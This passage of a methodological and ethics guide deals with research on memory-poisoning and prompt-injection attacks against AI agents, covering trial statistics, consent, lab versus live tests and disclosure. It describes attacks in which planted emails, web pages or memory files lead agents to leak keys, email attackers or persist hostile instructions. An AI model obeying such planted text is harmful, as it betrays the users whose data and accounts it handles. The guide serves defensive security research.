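| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

The first few trials are the most informative. Going from three trials to ten raises the bound by 37 percentage points, while going from ten to twenty adds only 12 points and doubles the number of planted notes. To show with the same confidence that the attack works at least 95% of the time, the team would need 59 successes in a row.

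Failures quickly reduce the lower bound on the attack's success rate, to about 61% with nine successes in ten trials and about 49% with eight. The team should set the number of trials in advance and report all of them. If it keeps trying until something works and reports only that attempt, readers cannot tell whether the attack is reliable or rarely works.

Li and colleagues ran each experiment with a real model five times and calculated a lower bound of 57% when all five runs had the same result. This differs slightly from the 55% in the table because they used the Wilson interval, another standard method. They appropriately claim only that no exception occurred in five runs, not that a result always holds.

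For a company, one reproducible success is normally enough, because its engineers can then take over the investigation. "Reproducible" means that the team has followed its own instructions a second time, from a clean start, and got the same result. Some programmes require more, such as OpenAI's safety bounty, where the behaviour must occur at least half the time. If the team wants statistical support for that claim, five successes in five trials would provide it, while eight in ten would fall just short.

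Researchers who need an accurate attack success rate should measure it on a private copy of the system and report that it describes the copy rather than the hosted product. A few live trials can then establish that the product has the flaw too.

Trials are independent only if no note survives from one to the next. A team testing on a live account cannot restore a clean copy, so it has to delete each note properly before planting another.

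### Deleting the note

Before planting a false memory, the team should find out whether the product can delete memories. It can ask the assistant to remember an ordinary fact, then delete that fact and check whether it reappears. If the team cannot remove the fact, it should not plant the false memory.

When the real test is over, the order of the steps matters:

1. Cancel any scheduled sessions, so that the assistant does not run during the clean-up.
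2. Delete the hostile email from the inbox and the bin.
3. Delete the note through the product's memory settings.
4. Delete the conversations in which the note appeared, since some products draw on old conversations as well as on saved memories.
5. Search the remaining memories for the marker and for any paraphrase of it.
6. Open a new session and repeat the harmless question from the test.

The team should not rely on the assistant's report that it has deleted something. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a tool printed "deleted" although the agent's software had refused the command. The researchers judged their results by inspecting the container. On a hosted service, the closest equivalent is to check the memory list in the settings, if there is one.

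The question in the final step should not contain the marker either. Asking whether the assistant still remembers the imaginary room tells it about the room, and the product may save the name again. Asking for a good place to meet the colleague is safer. The team can compare the answer with one it recorded before the test.

A few clean answers are weak evidence that the note is gone. If a surviving note affected 26% of answers, ten answers would still have a 5% chance of showing no trace of it. Li and colleagues also warn that copies can remain in summaries, backups and embeddings (numerical versions of a text that software uses for searching). Some products may condense old conversations into new memories later, so the team should check again after several days.

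Even then, a team outside the company can establish only that the note no longer appears where it can look. The team should give the company the account name, the marker and the time of the write, and ask it to confirm that its servers hold no active copy. Until the company answers, the team should keep control of the test account and use it for nothing else.

### Does a harmless payload replace consent?

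Some researchers have run tests beyond their own accounts and argued that their payload could do no harm. Two older studies and three from 2026 show how much depends on the rest of the study design.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined image collections used to train AI models. Many contain only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images separately. If a website's owner lets its domain expire, an attacker can buy it and serve different images. The researchers wanted to know whether people still downloaded these collections often enough for the attack to matter.

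The researchers could not measure real downloads in a laboratory, so they bought six expired domains from each of ten image collections and logged requests for a year, beginning in August 2022. Their servers returned a standard "not found" error to every image request. Each site's front page explained the study, gave a contact address and offered to return the domain if its owner had let it expire by accident. The researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test the effect of poisoned images, they replaced images in a copy of a collection on their own machines and trained a model on it.

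The people downloading the collections had not consented, but the experiment changed almost nothing for them, because the images were already missing and stayed missing. While the researchers owned the domains, no attacker could buy them. Asking for consent would also have been very difficult, because the researchers could not know who would download a collection until the download began. The researchers' university review board classed the study as exempt, and on these facts the decision to run it was sound.

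The researchers could still have used less capability in some respects. They stored each visitor's IP address only as a hash, a scrambled code. But there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the common older type, so unless the researchers also used a secret key, someone who obtained the hashes could hash every possible address and look for matches. The researchers later found that checking three of their domains identified downloads almost as well as checking all of them, so they might have managed with fewer, although they could hardly have known this at the start.

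In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted valuable information about a model from a live service, with its owner's permission. The last layer of a language model converts an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which contains far more than h tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of at most h independent patterns. By collecting enough lists and counting the patterns, the researchers could work out h, a confidential measure of the model's size. With about ten times as many queries, they could recover the layer itself, apart from an unknown mathematical transformation.

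"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" first tested its attack on six open models, where the researchers could check the answer. They then attacked five of OpenAI's production models, which they chose because they could get advance permission only for these. They extracted the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, although they estimated that they could have extracted the last layer for $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the hidden dimension was correct. Extracting these models' last layer too would have added little to the proof and put confidential information at risk.

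Carlini and colleagues also deleted the data from the attack and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish h for the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Their attack was in one sense more intrusive than buying expired domains, since it took secrets, but it is easier to justify because the secrets belonged to OpenAI, which had agreed to the attack.

The 2026 tests involved skills, which are packages of instructions that users install to teach an agent a new task. In January, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published one on the public registry for OpenClaw, which was then changing its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot. He used a flaw in the registry to add more than 4,000 false downloads, which made the skill look popular. Developers in seven countries installed it before he cancelled the experiment, according to The Stack. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*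 reports that the skill displayed a message telling users they had just been hacked "harmlessly".

Two months later, the security company Silverfort ran a similar test on a larger scale. Its *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that let anyone inflate a skill's download count on the same registry, by then called ClawHub. The company published a skill for managing Outlook mail and calendars and used the flaw to request more than 20,000 false downloads of it. Over six days, agents ran the skill about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Each time, the skill sent the user's name and the computer's domain name to Silverfort's server, through a function disguised as routine usage reporting.

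In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a third test, by the security firm AIR. The firm placed a skill in a different marketplace and advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and collected each user's email address. These figures come only from AIR, and The Hacker News advises scepticism because the company was launching its own competing marketplace.

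All three payloads were harmless in that they destroyed nothing, but each ran on the computers of people who thought they were installing something else. Those people had a right to decide what ran on their machines, and they lost it as soon as the skill started, whatever it did next. O'Reilly at least told them what had happened. Silverfort does not report asking users beforehand or informing them afterwards.

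Silverfort calls its payload "intentionally low-impact", but the payload collected usernames and company domain names, which together can identify a person and their employer. Silverfort needed neither to count installations, because the skill could have generated a random number on each computer and sent only that. The same applies to AIR, which says it used email addresses to count the agents it had reached. Both companies limited the damage their code could do but paid much less attention to the data it collected.

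Silverfort could also have proved the flaw without involving strangers. ClawHub's source code was public, so the company could have run a private copy of the registry and inflated a count there. It did ask its own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, and the agent picked the one the company had planted. The registry's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report. If Silverfort had reported it earlier, they might have fixed it before anyone installed the skill.

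A private copy would not show whether real people trust download counts, as Silverfort could point out, but O'Reilly had already shown in January that people would install a skill with a false count from this registry. A researcher who wanted better evidence could have recruited volunteers, told them the study was about how people choose software, and given them a mock registry on test machines. The volunteers might have been more careful than usual, making the result less realistic, but that drawback is modest compared with running hidden code on thousands of strangers' computers.

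A harmless payload can make it acceptable to test without consent when the people affected notice no change, the researchers collect almost nothing about them, and no other method would answer the question. The study of expired domains came close to meeting all these conditions. The test skills met none of them, and gentler payloads would not have made them acceptable, because the researchers would still have been running code on other people's computers under false pretences.

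## What a controlled test can and cannot show

A private copy of ClawHub could not have shown Silverfort whether real people trust download counts. Controlled tests also sometimes give badly wrong answers, so people who favour live tests can object to all laboratory work on the grounds that a safe experiment is worth little if its answer is wrong. But in the studies discussed here, the largest errors came from the design of the test, and attacking strangers would not have corrected them.

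### Where the test begins

An attack on an agent's memory works only if several steps succeed in turn:

P(attack works) = P(arrives) × P(stored | arrives) × P(acts | stored)

The vertical bar means "given that". The hostile text must reach the agent, and the agent must store it and later act on it. A study that begins with the text already in memory sets the first two probabilities to 1 and measures only the third, the probability that the agent acts on the stored text.

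*Bad Memory*, from July 2026, began this way. The researchers wrote hostile entries into the files that Claude Code and Codex use as memory, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. One entry told the agent to add code that printed the user's private login key. Another told it to install an old software package with known security flaws, and a third to recommend a particular credit card. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in ten trials.

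| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print the private key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Install the unsafe package | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Recommend the card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Mean of the three | 63.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 60.0% |

Agents can do harm once a hostile entry is in their files, but the individual figures are harder to interpret. With only ten trials, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. Each entry went into a different file, so a difference between rows may come from the file rather than the goal. GPT-5.2's 0% for the unsafe package does not show resistance, because the model accepted the instruction but never ran the command. In one case it moved the instruction into the file that loads at the start of every session.

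An attack can also have a low success rate and still leave a hostile entry behind. In a longer sequence of sessions, Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but the hostile entry was still in its file at the end of all ten trials. A user who later switched to a weaker model would still be at risk.

The researchers also tried to use outside content to make the agents overwrite their own memory files. They report that such attacks "do not trivially succeed", but give no rate and leave the question out of the main study. The table's figures assume that the hostile entry is already in memory. If an outsider could get the package entry stored in 5% of attempts, GPT-5.5's 80% would become 4%, even if every attempt reached the agent. The assumption is more realistic for people who copy configuration files from public websites, since they put the hostile entry in place themselves.

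Other researchers have had much more success getting agents to write malicious content to memory. Dash and colleagues gave their attacker no access to the memory and reported an average success rate of 50.46% on OpenClaw and Hermes. They found that agents designed to write and retrieve memory more aggressively were easier to exploit, which may explain part of the difference. How hard the attackers tried probably explains some of it too. *Bad Memory* describes only an initial exploration, whereas MemGhost used optimised emails and succeeded even against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit.

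The mail-assistant team should therefore report the success rate for each step separately. A reader who doubts that a stranger's email would reach the inbox, or that the assistant would save its contents, can then substitute a lower figure for that step.

### A bug in the memory tool

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) starts one step earlier, with hostile documents already in the collection that an agent searches. The user asks the agent to find compliance rules there and save them. The collection holds only three documents, two of them hostile, so the agent can hardly miss them. After two unrelated sessions, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeds if the agent uses the simulated tools to send an email to the attacker's address.

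The results from October 2026 cover 29 commercial model versions. The attack succeeded in 10 of 10 runs against six of them, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It succeeded in 5 of 10 runs against Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. These figures apply when a hostile document is already in the collection and the user has asked the agent to save what it finds. They do not measure how easily an outsider could get a document into a company's collection.

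An earlier version of the paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that commercial models often store a hostile rule but rarely act on it, because of a bug in the code connecting the models to their memory. The code passed one value too many, which pushed the others out of position, so the memory kept the rule's name and discarded its text. An agent that later recalled the rule got back a single word, without the attacker's address.

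Leong confirmed the explanation by running GPT-5.1 with and without the bug, using the same script on the same day. The attack succeeded in all 10 runs with the bug fixed and in none of the 10 with the bug put back. All 29 models then had to be tested again. The corrected paper also withdraws an earlier statement about disclosure to vendors.

The bug had also distorted the result for a defence that removes the agent's tool for recalling memories. With the broken memory, attacks on undefended agents almost never worked, so the defence appeared to make matters worse. In the corrected tests, attacks on undefended agents succeeded every time for both models. With the defence, the attack success rate was 0% for GPT-4.1-mini and 74.7% for GPT-5.1, which often found the hostile document again by searching the collection. The defended runs are older than the corrected ones, so the exact size of the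 improvement is uncertain.

An early screening of 21 models was misleading. The attack failed in all 210 runs because the collection contained no hostile document. Once hostile documents were added, the attack succeeded against three Gemini models that had looked resistant, in 1, 5 and 10 of 10 runs respectively.

The second choice was the wording of the final request. When the user asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs. When the user supplied the project news and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 copied the attacker on it in all 20 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0 of 40 runs to 6 of 20. Leong added the news and the instruction to send at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more, but the original results had shown only that the agents had no occasion to send anything.

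A live test on strangers would not have prevented these mistakes. A team can catch the first mistake if, before any attack, it saves a harmless fact, recalls it, and compares the two texts word for word. To avoid the others, the team should confirm that the agent retrieved the hostile text and that the final task gave the agent a real chance to do what the attacker wanted.

### What a simulation leaves out

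Even a well-designed simulation lacks parts of the real product. A copy without the vendor's filters makes attacks look easier than they are, while one without the product's hidden memory manager may make them look harder. Filters can also complicate laboratory results. In Leong's tests, a content filter ended every Claude Opus 5 session that retrieved a document. The attack failed in all ten runs, but Leong did not count the model as resistant because it never had to decide whether to save the rule.

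Vendors may also monitor their services. If the same hostile email reached thousands of inboxes, the mail provider might block the sender and the assistant's maker might change the product within hours. A simulation doesn't include these responses, so it tends to overstate how widely an attack would spread and how long it would keep working. The bias is much smaller for one email to one person, because a vendor is unlikely to notice it.

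Laboratory tests can overstate how often an attack works, because a simulated user asks exactly the question that triggers it, while a real user might not ask it for months or might delete the malicious email unread. Tests can also understate the risk, because most cover only a few sessions, while a real assistant may keep a false note through hundreds. A note with a 2% chance of affecting each session, independently of the others, would have an 87% chance of affecting at least one of the next hundred.

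Products also change faster than researchers can publish. A published success rate tends to be too high for a product that has since been repaired, and it can be too low for one that now runs a newer model. In Leong's tests, the attack succeeded in 1 of 10 runs against GPT-5 and in 10 of 10 against its successor, GPT-5.1. Results may vary even for the same model. GPT-5.5 sent information to the attacker in none of 10 runs on the first day and in 8 of 30 on the next, although that difference could be chance. A paper should therefore give the date of each test along with the model's name.

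A fixed attack may also understate what a determined attacker could do. Leong used one set of hostile documents throughout and succeeded in 6 of 10 runs against GPT-5-mini. *Trojan Hippo*, which adapted its attack to the target, reported an 85% success rate against the same model.

These biases do not cancel out predictably, so a team cannot correct a laboratory rate by dividing it by a standard factor. The team can learn more by checking the real product or looking at what attackers already do.

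### The real product, on the researchers' own accounts

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants using only their own accounts, so the consequences fell on their own data and homes. They put hostile instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, then asked the assistant ordinary questions such as what meetings were coming up. They analysed 14 attack scenarios, in which the assistant might delete calendar events, start a video call or open the windows of a smart home.

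The researchers tested the product itself, so Google could not reply that they had built a weak imitation. Its official response still called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working. But Google also made the repairs a high priority, which suggests the evidence was persuasive enough to act on.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They adapted a method from car security that combines the severity of each attack with a "likelihood" score. This score is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user action that the attack needs. Most of the attacks had the same ratings:

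(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". None of the six ratings measures how often anyone attempts the attack or how often it succeeds, so "very likely" means "easy to attempt". The 73% is a share of the threats on the researchers' list, so it does not show what share of users are in danger.

Tests on the researchers' own accounts also cannot show which settings other people use. Whether a stranger's invitation appears in a calendar automatically depends on the owner's settings. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people probably keep the default, but they did not survey users.

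The paper is weaker evidence about memory poisoning than its list of scenarios suggests. The list includes planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, but the paper cites an earlier blog post for this instead of demonstrating it again. The attacks the researchers carried out themselves affected the current conversation. The researchers also reassessed the threats, taking Google's new defences into account, and rated the remaining risk very low to medium, so the 73% figure describes an earlier version of the product.

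### Attacks already under way

Researchers can also study attacks that other people have launched. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant advertising in the memories of AI assistants. Their websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

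Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. They traced the practice to free tools that marketers can add to a website. The researchers did not need to attack strangers to learn this, because the companies were already doing so.

Microsoft's counts show that businesses attempt memory poisoning, but not how often it works. Microsoft counted different wordings and gives no figures for how many people clicked a link, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later recommendations changed. It says the links' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

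The search method also limits what the counts can show about the attackers. Microsoft found only legitimate businesses, but it was counting promotional requests in links, so a criminal who hid a false bank account in an invoice would not appear in the count.

An outside team copying this method should use public webpages rather than other people's email, which Microsoft handles as a provider. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for phrases typical of prompt injection. About half the matches were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. After removing these, they found hostile or manipulative instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The true number may be higher, because a keyword search misses unfamiliar wording.

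They then tested such instructions on 13 models in 5,200 controlled trials. The models obeyed in at most 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. These rates are far below those in most laboratory studies of memory attacks, but they don't refute those studies, which test what a skilled attacker could put on the web. The trials used what is there now. Many of the instructions were crude, such as one telling the model to return random numbers, and some came from website owners trying to keep AI programs away from their content. The trials also didn't test whether an instruction would survive in memory.

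### From "this can happen" to a rate

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim, and researchers get into trouble mainly when they use one kind to support another's claim.

| Evidence | What the researchers can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A note placed directly in a test agent's memory | This agent can act on a false note | Whether an outsider can get the note stored |
| The whole attack on a private copy | An outsider can do this to this version, at this rate under test conditions | Whether the hosted product behaves the same way |
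| The hosted product, on the researchers' accounts | The product had this flaw on the date of the test | How often users meet the necessary conditions |
| Attempts found in email or on the web | People are trying this | How many attempts succeed |
| A vendor's records of attempts, memory writes and later effects | This happens to users at about this rate | How many cases the vendor failed to detect |

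A benchmark success rate can be precise without measuring how common an attack is in deployed systems, a limit that Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge for their own result in *MemForm*. They count only questions that a model answers as intended both with no memory and with a clean one, then measure how often a poisoned memory changes the answer. This method is good for isolating the effect of the memory, but it excludes questions on which the model was already unreliable.

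None of the studies discussed here establishes how often memory poisoning harms users. To calculate that rate, someone would need to know how many people used an assistant over a given period, how many of them received a hostile text, and how often the assistant stored it and later acted on it. A vendor is in the best position to find out, because it can inspect its own records without attacking anyone.

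Testing on strangers would not fill this gap, which removes much of the remaining case for such tests. If the mail-assistant team sent its email to a thousand unsuspecting users, it would learn how often its own attack worked on them, but not how often real attackers send such emails, how good those emails are or how many people they reach.

If the team's attack works on a private copy and then in five of five trials on its own hosted account, the team can report that on that date a stranger's email could plant a lasting false note in the product in at least 55% of attempts under the test's conditions. A vendor can decide that this flaw needs fixing without knowing how many users it has already harmed.

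## Reporting a flaw in agent memory

A team that can plant a lasting false note in an agent's memory with one email has knowledge that would help both the vendor and a thief. Researchers usually handle such knowledge through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the responsible parties privately and giving them time to fix the flaw before publishing it. This private period is called an embargo.

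The practice developed for ordinary software, where a flaw is usually in one product and a new version removes it. Memory flaws are harder to deal with because several companies may share the fault, and an updated assistant can still read false notes that the old version saved.

### From the first message to publication

The mail-assistant team should report the flaw as soon as it has reproduced it from a clean start. It should not delay the report because of a pending paper, since USENIX lets authors disclose flaws to vendors while a submission is under anonymous review.

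The report should go to the vendor's security contact, which a disclosure policy or bounty page normally names, because a support desk may not recognise a security report. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* includes the security company's log of its attempt to report that comments on a web page could alter or leak ChatGPT's saved memories. Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform. A week later OpenAI asked for the technical details of the support ticket, and Tenable had to explain that it was reporting a security issue. The holidays may partly explain this. A dated log like Tenable's is worth keeping, because a researcher who later publishes without the vendor's agreement may have to show what they tried first.

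In the first message, the team need only name the product and the effect and ask for a secure way to send the rest. If the vendor uses an AI agent to sort incoming reports, a message that quotes the hostile email could plant the note in the vendor's system. The team should put the email's text in an encrypted attachment and explain what it is.

After that, the team could follow this timetable:

1. On day 0, send the full report and give the intended publication date.
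2. By day 7, if only a machine has replied, write again by another route, such as to a named member of the security staff.
3. By day 14, if nobody has engaged with the report, take it to a coordinator.
4. Around day 45, ask when the fix will arrive and what will happen to notes already in users' memories.
5. On day 90, publish, unless a fix is days away or users need a little longer to install it.

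The 90-day deadline is a custom that Google's Project Zero did much to establish. Project Zero looks for flaws in widely used software and normally gives the vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, Project Zero withholds the technical details for another 30 days so that people can install it. The deadline gives a slow vendor a reason to act, and the researcher does not have to keep deciding whether to wait longer.

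A coordinator passes reports between researchers and vendors. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, can approach a company that ignores outsiders, or tell several companies about a shared flaw at once. Its usual deadline is 45 days. CISA does similar work for the US government and may publish after 45 days if a vendor does not respond. Neither can force a private company to fix its product, but a message from either is harder to dismiss than one from an unknown student.

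If the vendor has not replied by the deadline, the team should publish enough information for users to protect themselves. For the mail assistant, that means naming the product, describing the effect and explaining how to inspect the memory or turn it off. If attackers start using the flaw before the deadline, users need that advice immediately.

### Who has to fix it

Each of the four companies behind the mail assistant can plausibly blame another. The model's maker can point out that the agent software controls what enters memory. The agent company can answer that the model selected the note for saving. The database company stored exactly what the agent sent it, and the mail company delivered an ordinary email.

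The team can narrow down which part causes the flaw by changing one part at a time on a private copy. If the false note gets through with three different models, the agent software is the better place to fix the flaw. If it gets through with only one, the team should also send the report to that model's maker. In either case, the team should tell the agent company first, because it chose the parts and can change how they fit together.

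A recent flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running agents inside a sandbox, involved a similar division. According to SiliconANGLE, a visit to a malicious website could let an attacker take control of Ollama, a separate program that NemoClaw can use to run the agent's model. The security firm Oasis reported the flaw to Nvidia's product security team before publishing.

Software that people install themselves also has an operator, the person or company running it. An operator may have changed the settings, and nobody may have a complete list of operators. The developers can publish a fix, but they cannot install it on other people's machines or clean the memory there.

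### CVE numbers for AI flaws

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public reference number for one flaw. It lets the vendor, the press and the person who installs updates know they are discussing the same problem, and security software can search for it automatically. Many vendors can issue numbers for their own products, and GitHub can issue them for open-source projects it hosts. A researcher normally asks the vendor for a number first.

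The CVE rules treat a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A stranger who changes what an assistant remembers has damaged the integrity of its data, so a memory flaw plausibly counts as one. But the vendor can reply that no code failed, because the software saved what the model selected, and that the poor selection was an ordinary model error.

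That reply is more convincing when an assistant misjudges one odd email than when it lets any web page write to a user's lasting memory. In the second case, the design gives strangers a power that only the user should have. The team should say this in its report, because writing that "the model believed a false statement" could lead the vendor to send the report to the people who work on model behaviour.

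Vendors sometimes assign CVE numbers to findings of this kind, as Microsoft has for Copilot. Kayssel's *MCP Security* lists one, CVE-2026-24299, for an attack that uses memory poisoning to install a lasting back door. Johann Rehberger, who found the attack, had received a very different response from another company two years earlier.

### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

Rehberger gives his own timeline in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In April 2023 he reported that ChatGPT could leak data by displaying an image whose web address carried the user's text to an attacker's server. OpenAI added a check on such addresses that December, but only in the web version.

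After OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT, Rehberger reported in May 2024 that a website could make it save false memories. OpenAI closed the ticket, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he sent a demonstration in which a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. From then on, ChatGPT sent everything the user typed, along with its own replies, to an outside server, even in new conversations. OpenAI released a fix in September, and Rehberger presented the attack publicly on 20 September.

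Sending the most alarming demonstration possible is not always the best choice, because the vendor may fix only the damage it shows. The June report succeeded where the May one had failed, but OpenAI's September fix only closed the route by which the images leaked data. Embrace The Red states that a website or document could still write to the memory, which was the weakness reported in the closed May ticket.

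That weakness remained long after the fix. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack in which a user shared a file with ChatGPT and instructions in the file entered its memory. OpenAI patched the flaws in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

The mail-assistant team should therefore report the false note as the flaw and the misdirected mail as one possible consequence. It can ask how the vendor will keep strangers' text out of memory and how the vendor will limit the harm when some gets in anyway. If the vendor answers only the second question, the team can keep the first open and ask for a separate ticket.

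### Claude Code's memory files in 2026

Cisco found a different way to tamper with memory in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user asked the agent to set up a downloaded project and approved the installation of a software package. A script in the package then rewrote the agent's memory files for every project, along with settings that affect every session. It also changed the user's command-line settings so that memory would turn back on if the user disabled it.

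The researchers began with a harmless instruction to start each reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code obeyed on every prompt. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it directly in the project's code, where anyone with the code could read it.

Claude Code used to load the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, among its most authoritative instructions. Anthropic stopped this in version 2.1.50. It also told the researchers that it regards the machine's user and any script that runs with the user's permissions as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

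Anthropic has a point, because a hostile script with those permissions can already read the user's files and do plenty of damage without the agent's help. But the script's effect on memory is harder to notice than the effects of most malware. A user might delete the package, open an unrelated project months later and still get the attacker's advice. Anthropic changed the product without accepting all of Cisco's view of who was responsible. A researcher can usually be content with that, because a repair protects users whether or not the vendor calls the problem a vulnerability.

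Cisco's account gives neither a CVE number nor the date of the original report, so an outsider cannot tell how long the repair took. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the Cisco researchers calls the change the right fix for the path they found, but asks how many other agents still trust their memories in the same way.

### Ruflo in 2026

Ruflo is an open-source program that coordinates groups of coding agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*, the security firm Noma found that Ruflo's default installation left its main control point open to the network without a password. An attacker could use it to run commands, read the operator's access keys and alter a memory store that influenced the answers all users received.

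Noma reported the flaw on 30 June, and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026). Forkast dates the public advisory to 1 July and Noma's detailed post to 29 July, which gave operators four weeks to update before the full explanation was public. The fix was quick partly because developers have known for decades that a control point needs a password. They have no equally obvious fix for an assistant that accepts a plausible email as true.

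The CVE record, MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), followed on 9 July. It gives CVE-2026-59726 the maximum severity score of 10 and classifies it under three conventional weaknesses, including missing authentication. The poisoning appears only in the description, as one of several things an attacker could do. According to the description, version 3.16.3 fixes the issue.

That is true of the open control point. But according to Forkast, Ruflo's memory store keeps its entries across updates. An administrator who reads the record and only installs the new version may therefore leave an attacker's entries in use. The record has no field for telling administrators to check what the old version stored, but a sentence in the description would have been enough. Researchers who help draft a CVE record for a memory flaw should ask for that sentence.

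| Case | Reported | Vendor's response | What the fix left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories in ChatGPT | May 2024 | Closed the ticket as model safety | Outside text could still write to memory |
| Data leak through ChatGPT's memory | June 2024 | Fixed in September 2024 | The same weakness |
| Claude Code's memory files | No date given | Changed in version 2.1.50 | Files and settings altered before the update |
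| Ruflo's open control point | 30 June 2026 | Fixed within 24 hours | Entries already in the memory store |

### What to put in a memory report

Any good report identifies the product and version, gives the date of the test and the steps to repeat it, and states how many attempts succeeded. A memory report needs several more things, shown here for the mail assistant:

- How the entry got in. The assistant summarised an inbox containing a stranger's email and saved the claim in it, although the user had not asked it to remember anything.
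- Where the entry is. It appeared in the saved-memories list, and a paraphrase turned up in the summary of an old conversation.
- How to find and delete it. Deleting the saved memory left the paraphrase, which disappeared only when the team deleted the conversation.
- Who may be affected. Any user with memory switched on who asks for an inbox summary is exposed. The team could not tell whether co-workers share a store.
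- What the team did with its own entries. The report lists each one with its time and exact text, and includes the memory list from before the test and after the clean-up.

The fourth item is easy to understate. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco warns that one poisoned entry can spread between sessions, users and subagents, the helper agents that a main agent passes work to. The team should say which of these kinds of spread it tested and which it only inferred from the design.

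The vendor may fail to reproduce the attack even with good instructions, because other memories can affect the outcome. For one simulated assistant, Piet and colleagues shuffled the 100 ordinary conversations between the attack and its trigger. With one type of memory, the attack succeeded every time in 14 of the 20 orderings and much less often in the other six. A vendor who tested one of those six might close the report. The team should send a copy of the test account's whole memory, which is safe to share because everything in the account is invented.

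The instructions for finding planted entries have to work on notes the team did not write. Searching for the team's imaginary meeting room will find the team's own note, but a thief would have planted a bank account or an address. The report should describe what all entries planted by this route have in common. With the mail assistant, each would come from a session where the agent read outside mail and the user did not ask it to save anything. If the product does not record where an entry came from, the vendor cannot search this way. The team should say so, because recording the source of each memory may be the most useful repair it can suggest.

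### Cleaning up after the patch

The vendor of a hosted assistant can search its own servers for suspicious memory entries, but each operator of installed software has to do the search themselves, so the security notice needs to include instructions. After the Ruflo fix, Noma advised operators, in a statement quoted by Forkast, to replace their AI access keys, check the memory for tampering and rebuild the containers from a clean image. Rebuilding a container replaces the program, but it would not remove a poisoned memory from a database kept on a separate disk, which is a common setup.

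An operator who cleans the memory before installing the update may have to clean it again. Saving a copy before deleting anything is also worthwhile, since the copy may be the only record of what the attacker planted and when.

Some of the damage may lie outside the memory. In *When the AI Forgets What It Knows*, Munera advises Claude Code users to manually review memory files written before the update and to check their command-line settings for unexpected changes. Users should also check what the agent produced in the meantime. If a poisoned agent put an access key into a project's code, the key stays there after the note is removed, and the owner needs to replace it.

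Deciding what to delete can be difficult because a false address looks just like a true one, and only the user may be able to tell them apart. Wiping the whole memory is safer, but it destroys everything the user wanted the assistant to keep. For the mail assistant, a reasonable compromise would be to list every contact detail saved since the vulnerable version appeared and ask the user to confirm each one. Until the user confirms a detail, the assistant should ask before using it.

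### When many products share the flaw

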